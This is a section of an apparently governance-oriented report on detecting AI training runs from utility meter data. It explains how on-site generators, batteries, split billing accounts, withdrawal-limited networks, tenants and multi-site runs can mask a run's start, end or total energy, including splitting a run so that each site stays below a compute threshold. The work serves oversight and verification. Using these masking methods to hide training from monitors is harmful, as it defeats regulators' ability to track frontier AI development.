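Information from outside the meter could help more, because it can rule out sites that aren't training. Suppose delivery records show that only 10 of the 100 sites have thousands of AI accelerators, including the 5 that are training. That rules out the mines and most of the supercomputers, and at the same error rates 83% of the flags would be right. But the other five sites would mostly be running inference, and fully loaded inference servers are among the hardest loads to tell from training. If the test flagged half of those sites instead of a fifth, 66% of its flags would be right.

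## On-site power, shared sites and multiple meters

A site's revenue meter measures the power crossing the delivery point. Generators, batteries and other customers on the site's side of that point can raise or lower the reading while a training run continues unchanged. In many of these cases, a second meter on the site would show whether the training run caused the change.

### From the delivery point to the chips

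Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, describe the usual path. The campus distributes power at 34.5 kilovolts, and transformers reduce it to 480 volts in each data hall, where the servers' own power supplies do the final conversion. On-site gas generators produce power at 13 to 19 kilovolts, and transformers raise it to the same 34.5 kilovolts. The generators therefore join the system between the revenue meter and the halls. For any interval,

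campus load = revenue meter + generation + battery discharge − battery charging

where the revenue meter's figure is imports minus exports, and the campus load includes computers, cooling and losses. An analyst who has only the first term on the right has to assume that the others did not change.

Submeters sit on the customer's side of the delivery point and measure part of a site, such as a data hall, a generator or a tenant's supply. One design by Newkirk and colleagues has data halls of about 30 MW. A 200 MW campus built this way would have about seven halls and could have a submeter on each.

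### Generators and net load

If a campus uses 200 MW and its own generators supply 80 MW of that, the revenue meter reads 120 MW. If the generators trip, the grid makes up the difference and the reading rises by 80 MW, as it would if an 80 MW training run had started. Adding the generator meter's reading to the revenue meter's shows that the campus load did not change.

| Interval ending | Revenue meter | Generator meter | Campus load |
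|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 120 MW | 80 MW | 200 MW |
| 14:15 | 173.3 MW | 26.7 MW | 200 MW |
| 14:30 | 200 MW | 0 MW | 200 MW |

If the generators come back on two weeks later, the reading falls back to 120 MW, and the repair looks like a two-week training run. The clocks on the generator meter and the revenue meter also have to match, though an error of under a minute hardly matters for a change this large.

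On-site generation also distorts meter readings during the steady period. Gas turbines produce less in hot weather, so the net load rises on hot afternoons by more than the extra cooling explains. An 80 MW solar field would reduce the net load of a site drawing a flat 200 MW to about 120 MW at noon on a clear day and leave it at 200 MW overnight. That daily swing could hide a training run from an analyst looking for a flat load. Solar output does not affect the night readings, so the analyst can still use them to find the day a run began or ended.

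On-site generation also affects energy estimates. If on-site generators had supplied 20 of the 50 MW in the 48 GWh example, the revenue meter would have recorded only 28.8 GWh, and every estimate of the number of accelerators or operations based on it would be 40% too low.

Data centers are adding generation faster than utilities can connect them to the grid. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, ran partly on gas turbines beside the building in its first year, while the company waited for more grid power. The local utility's meter readings from that year would not include the power from the turbines.

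Some campuses may never connect to the grid. Newkirk and colleagues modeled sites across the continental United States and found that off-grid solar panels and batteries, wired together in direct current, were the cheapest option in 85% of locations once they counted the value of the computing lost while waiting for power. The share fell to 55% if gas turbines arrived faster. The model doesn't forecast what companies will build, but a fully off-grid campus has no delivery point and no revenue meter, so the only records of its power use would be its own.

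### Private-use networks in Texas

Texas has formal rules for sites that combine load and generation. ERCOT's *Section 2* (2024), its list of definitions, calls such a site a private use network: a network connected to the transmission grid that contains load ERCOT does not meter directly, typically because on-site generation offsets it. (ERCOT uses "net load" for something else, the demand in a period minus wind and solar generation.)

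According to *Co-Located Load & Generation in ERCOT* (Moorty, 2025), a site that combines load and generation typically has one meter, at the point of interconnection. ERCOT settles the net energy through that meter in each 15-minute interval, charging the site as a load if it took more than it delivered and paying it as a generator if it delivered more. Only the net amount counts toward ERCOT's total load.

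A file that leaves out the export channel can therefore overstate a site's net imports. If a site imports 30 MW for ten minutes and exports 30 MW for the next five, the meter stores 5,000 kWh of imports and 2,500 kWh of exports. ERCOT settles the difference, which averages 10 MW over the 15 minutes, but the import channel alone would give 20 MW.

Moorty gives the example of a data center with 400 MW of load and 500 MW of backup generation. The owner can register the generators in one of two ways, which affects what records exist. If it registers them as a full market resource, it can sell only the 100 MW that the load doesn't need, and it has to send ERCOT live data and an hourly plan for the next 168 hours. The plan gives the surplus left after the load's planned use. If the data center expected its load to rise from 320 to 400 MW when a training run began, the plan should show the surplus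 falling from 180 to 100 MW at that hour, up to a week in advance. Generator maintenance would also reduce the surplus, so a drop is evidence of when a run was expected to begin but not proof.

Owners have a reason to choose the other registration, "settlement only", because it avoids those obligations and lets them run the generators when prices are high. The net load then falls whenever power is expensive, whatever the computers are doing. Transmission charges are another reason to run the generators, because they depend on a large customer's demand at the four summer peaks. Moorty puts the saving at more than $50,000 a year for each megawatt avoided at all four, so running 80 MW of generators through those peaks would save over $4 million a year. Nobody knows in advance which afternoon will set the peak, so the generators would probably run on several. Dips on the hottest afternoons usually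 suggest a cryptocurrency mine, but at a site with generators they are also consistent with uninterrupted training. When Moorty wrote, Texas legislators were considering a minimum transmission charge for these sites, which would weaken the incentive.

A newer arrangement can make the meter reading flat. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the Texas utility commission approved "withdrawal-limited" private use networks on 18 June 2026, effective 11 July. These networks contain generation and at least one large load, and an ERCOT study sets the maximum power they may take from the grid. If the limit were 120 MW and the generators covered everything above it, a training run that raised the campus load from 100 to 180 MW would raise the meter reading by only 20 MW. If the same site served users instead, with a load that varied between 140 and 180 MW every day, the meter would show a constant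 120 MW. The meter data would therefore be unreliable for identifying a run's start, steady period or stop, and a flat reading would reflect the connection limit.

A generator meter resolves most of this, but whether an outsider can find one depends on the site. ERCOT publishes a list, updated at least monthly, of the generators in private use networks, with each one's capacity and the date it joined the list. An analyst can use it to check whether a site's readings might be net of on-site generation. The list doesn't include output figures or information about the loads. A generator's owner can also take the data center out of the netting arrangement if the utility and the other parties behind the meter agree. The data center then gets its own settlement meter, and an analyst would want those readings.

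Generators that never export may not appear in ERCOT's market data at all. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026) describe a proposal to define this "non-settled generation" and to require relays that stop power from flowing to the grid within a few seconds. The same proposal would require owners of more than 10 MW to supply live data, according to ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026). If the rule takes effect in that form, ERCOT would have the on-site generation data needed to calculate total power use at many large campuses. State law already requires a power company to notify ERCOT before it net-meters a new large load with a generator that was operating on its own in September 2025, according to the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Co-Location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. An analyst could learn from the notice that the meter would soon record the net of the load and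 the generator's output.

### Batteries

A battery can supply only the energy it has stored. A 100 MWh battery can supply 25 MW for four hours or 50 MW for two, after which it has to recharge. The run in the 48 GWh example used 50 MW for 960 hours, so the battery could have powered it for two hours, about 0.2% of the total. Newkirk and colleagues model storage as packs that each deliver 60 MW for four hours, or 240 MWh. Supplying the whole run would take 200 of those packs, fully charged.

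A battery can, however, make a start look more gradual at the meter. An operator might want this because a sudden 80 MW increase can strain the local grid. If the battery supplied all 80 MW at first and then reduced its output steadily to zero, its 100 MWh would last 2.5 hours, since ½ × 80 × 2.5 = 100. The meter would show a ramp over ten 15-minute intervals instead of a step. The method for timing a ramp from its interval readings would put the start at the middle of the ramp, 75 minutes late.

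That delay is the most a battery of this size can cause, however the operator runs it, provided it doesn't recharge in between. Each megawatt-hour it supplies replaces one that the meter would have recorded, so

largest delay = stored energy ÷ size of the step

which is 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 hours. The 240 MWh pack could delay the same step by up to three hours. Shifting it by a full day would take 1,920 MWh. At the end of a run, a battery that is empty can charge as the computers stop, which keeps the reading up and makes the stop look late by a similar amount, or slightly more because of charging losses.

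Daily use of a battery mainly affects the steady period. Suppose a campus with a flat 100 MW load discharges its battery at 25 MW for four hours each afternoon to avoid high prices. If charging and discharging lose 15% of the energy, recharging takes 118 MWh, or about 15 MW for eight hours overnight. The meter reads 75 MW in the afternoon, 115 MW at night and 100 MW otherwise. An analyst might take the 40 MW swing as evidence against training, although inference for users usually peaks during the day and this load peaks at night. Daily totals remove nearly all of the effect, since the campus draws 2,418 MWh a day with the battery and 2,400 MWh without it, a difference of less than 1%. Data from a separate meter on the battery would let the analyst recover the 15-minute load as well.

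Cost limits how much a developer can smooth a steady load with solar panels and batteries. Butt and colleagues calculated that spending $100 million on them could reduce the grid capacity a data center needs by about 6% for a nearly flat load, or around 5 MW for a site that peaks at 88 MW, and by 13.3% for a load with a stronger daily cycle. Even the larger reduction would leave most of an 80 MW step visible at the meter.

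### Several delivery points and one bill

Large campuses often have more than one delivery point, so that a fault on one line doesn't cut off the whole site. When a utility takes one line out for maintenance, the operator may move 50 MW from delivery point A to delivery point B. A's reading falls by 50 MW and B's rises by the same amount, although the computers keep running throughout. Someone with only A's readings would conclude that a training run had stopped at that time, and someone with only B's would conclude that one had started.

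Totalized billing avoids this error because the utility adds the readings from all the meters for each interval and bills the customer for the sum. It can also give a lower peak. If A reaches 100 MW at noon while B is at 60, and B reaches 100 MW at midnight while A is at 60, the separate peaks add up to 200 MW but the totalized peak is 160 MW. The totalized series is better for dating a run across a campus, though it doesn't show where on the campus the load was. It can also show a false drop in campus load if one meter's readings are missing and the total treats them as zero.

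In Texas, one account number can cover several delivery points, so a series that looks like one meter may already be a sum. At a site with generation, ERCOT allows separate connections to count as one if they are at the same substation and voltage, or if they share a switchyard, are no more than 400 yards apart and there is enough generation to serve the whole load. The netted loads may not have another route to the grid, except for up to 500 kW of emergency and maintenance supply. The net series for such a site should therefore include everything it takes from the grid.

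Conversely, a Texas retail customer with a load above 1 MW can split one meter's data into as many as four accounts, each with its own retailer, and can choose how to divide it. For example, one account might take a fixed block of 100 MW and another everything above it. If the site then goes from 120 to 200 MW, the second account rises from 20 to 100 MW, but the first would show a constant load, with no sign of the increase. ERCOT receives data for the split accounts but not for the original meter. The utility is the better place to ask because it has both, which it needs to check that the accounts add up to the meter's total.

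### Several tenants behind one meter

Many data centers rent space to other companies. If five tenants each have 40 MW of equipment and one finishes a training run on the day another opens a new service, the delivery-point reading may barely change. If only one of these changes happens, the reading shows the correct date but not which tenant was responsible. This problem affects both the start and the end of a run.

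Other tenants also make small changes harder to find. If the loads of five tenants each vary independently by 3 MW, the campus total varies by 3 × √5 = 6.7 MW. The smallest day-long change worth marking then rises from 1.8 MW to about 4 MW. A tenant meter removes both problems, and landlords commonly have one because they charge tenants for power. It will record a smaller step than the meter at the delivery point if it leaves out the shared cooling plant. If cooling and electrical losses add 10% to 20%, a 40 MW step on the tenant's meter is a 44 to 48 MW step at the delivery point.

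Some records show who shares a connection. ERCOT's *Withdrawal-Limited Private Use Network Designation* (2026) is a form for the new limited networks, and every customer with load behind the connection must be listed on it and sign it. A new owner must submit an updated form within ten days of a transfer. The form does not record how much each customer draws, and it may list only the landlord for a building full of tenants.

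### New buildings filling up

The load of a growing campus rises even when no training run begins. If technicians fill a 30 MW hall over three weeks and the servers start running jobs as they are installed, the load climbs by about 1.4 MW a day. The start of a training run in that hall is then as hard to date as that of any run that ramps up gradually, especially if the operator begins training on the finished racks while the rest are still arriving.

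A new hall can also make the end of a run harder to identify. Suppose a run raises a campus's load from 20 to 100 MW, and a new hall starts drawing 30 MW for inference on the afternoon the run ends. The campus reading falls only to 50 MW, which might suggest that part of the run continued. Submeters on each hall would show load falling by 80 MW in the old halls and rising by 30 MW in the new one.

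The date a utility or market operator allows a building to connect is a poor substitute for meter data. Moorty's count of large loads separately lists projects that ERCOT had approved to draw power but had not yet seen operating. A training run in such a building could not begin before approval, but it could begin months later.

Hall submeters can also show how widely a job is spread, which the delivery-point meter cannot. If a breaker fails in hall 3 and halls 1 and 2 drop to idle in the same interval, one synchronized job probably covered all three. This works only if the fault is confined to one hall. Submeters are no better than the revenue meter for distinguishing steady inference from training. They may also be less accurate, and the retention rules for billing records may not cover their data.

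### One run across several sites

Developers can also spread a run over more than one campus. Each site's revenue meter then correctly dates that site's share of the run. If the operator adds a second campus three weeks after the first, the run starts when power use rises at the first campus and ends when it falls at the last campus still training. A single site's readings contain both dates only if that site took part throughout.

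The size estimate is more vulnerable than the dates when a run is split across sites. Suppose three sites with H100s each use 48 GWh on the same run. Each is below the 79 GWh that would correspond to 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization, but their combined 144 GWh is well above it.

The timing of load steps can link sites to the same job. Suppose each site has one large step a week on average, or one in 672 15-minute intervals. The chance that an unrelated step at site B falls within one interval of a given step at site A is about 3 in 672, or 0.4%. The chance that sites B and C both match it is about 0.002%. Matching starts followed by matching faults would be strong evidence of a shared job if nothing else affected the sites together. The evidence is weaker for sites in the same region, because a price spike or a line fault can change the load at all of them at once.

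The analyst also has to align the series from different sites in time. A step in load at 14:00 in Texas occurs at 15:00 Ohio time, and a site with only hourly load reports can't be matched to the quarter-hour. Dating a run spread across several campuses requires readings from every site, or the developer's own record of which machines worked on the job, because a submeter on one campus records only part of the run.
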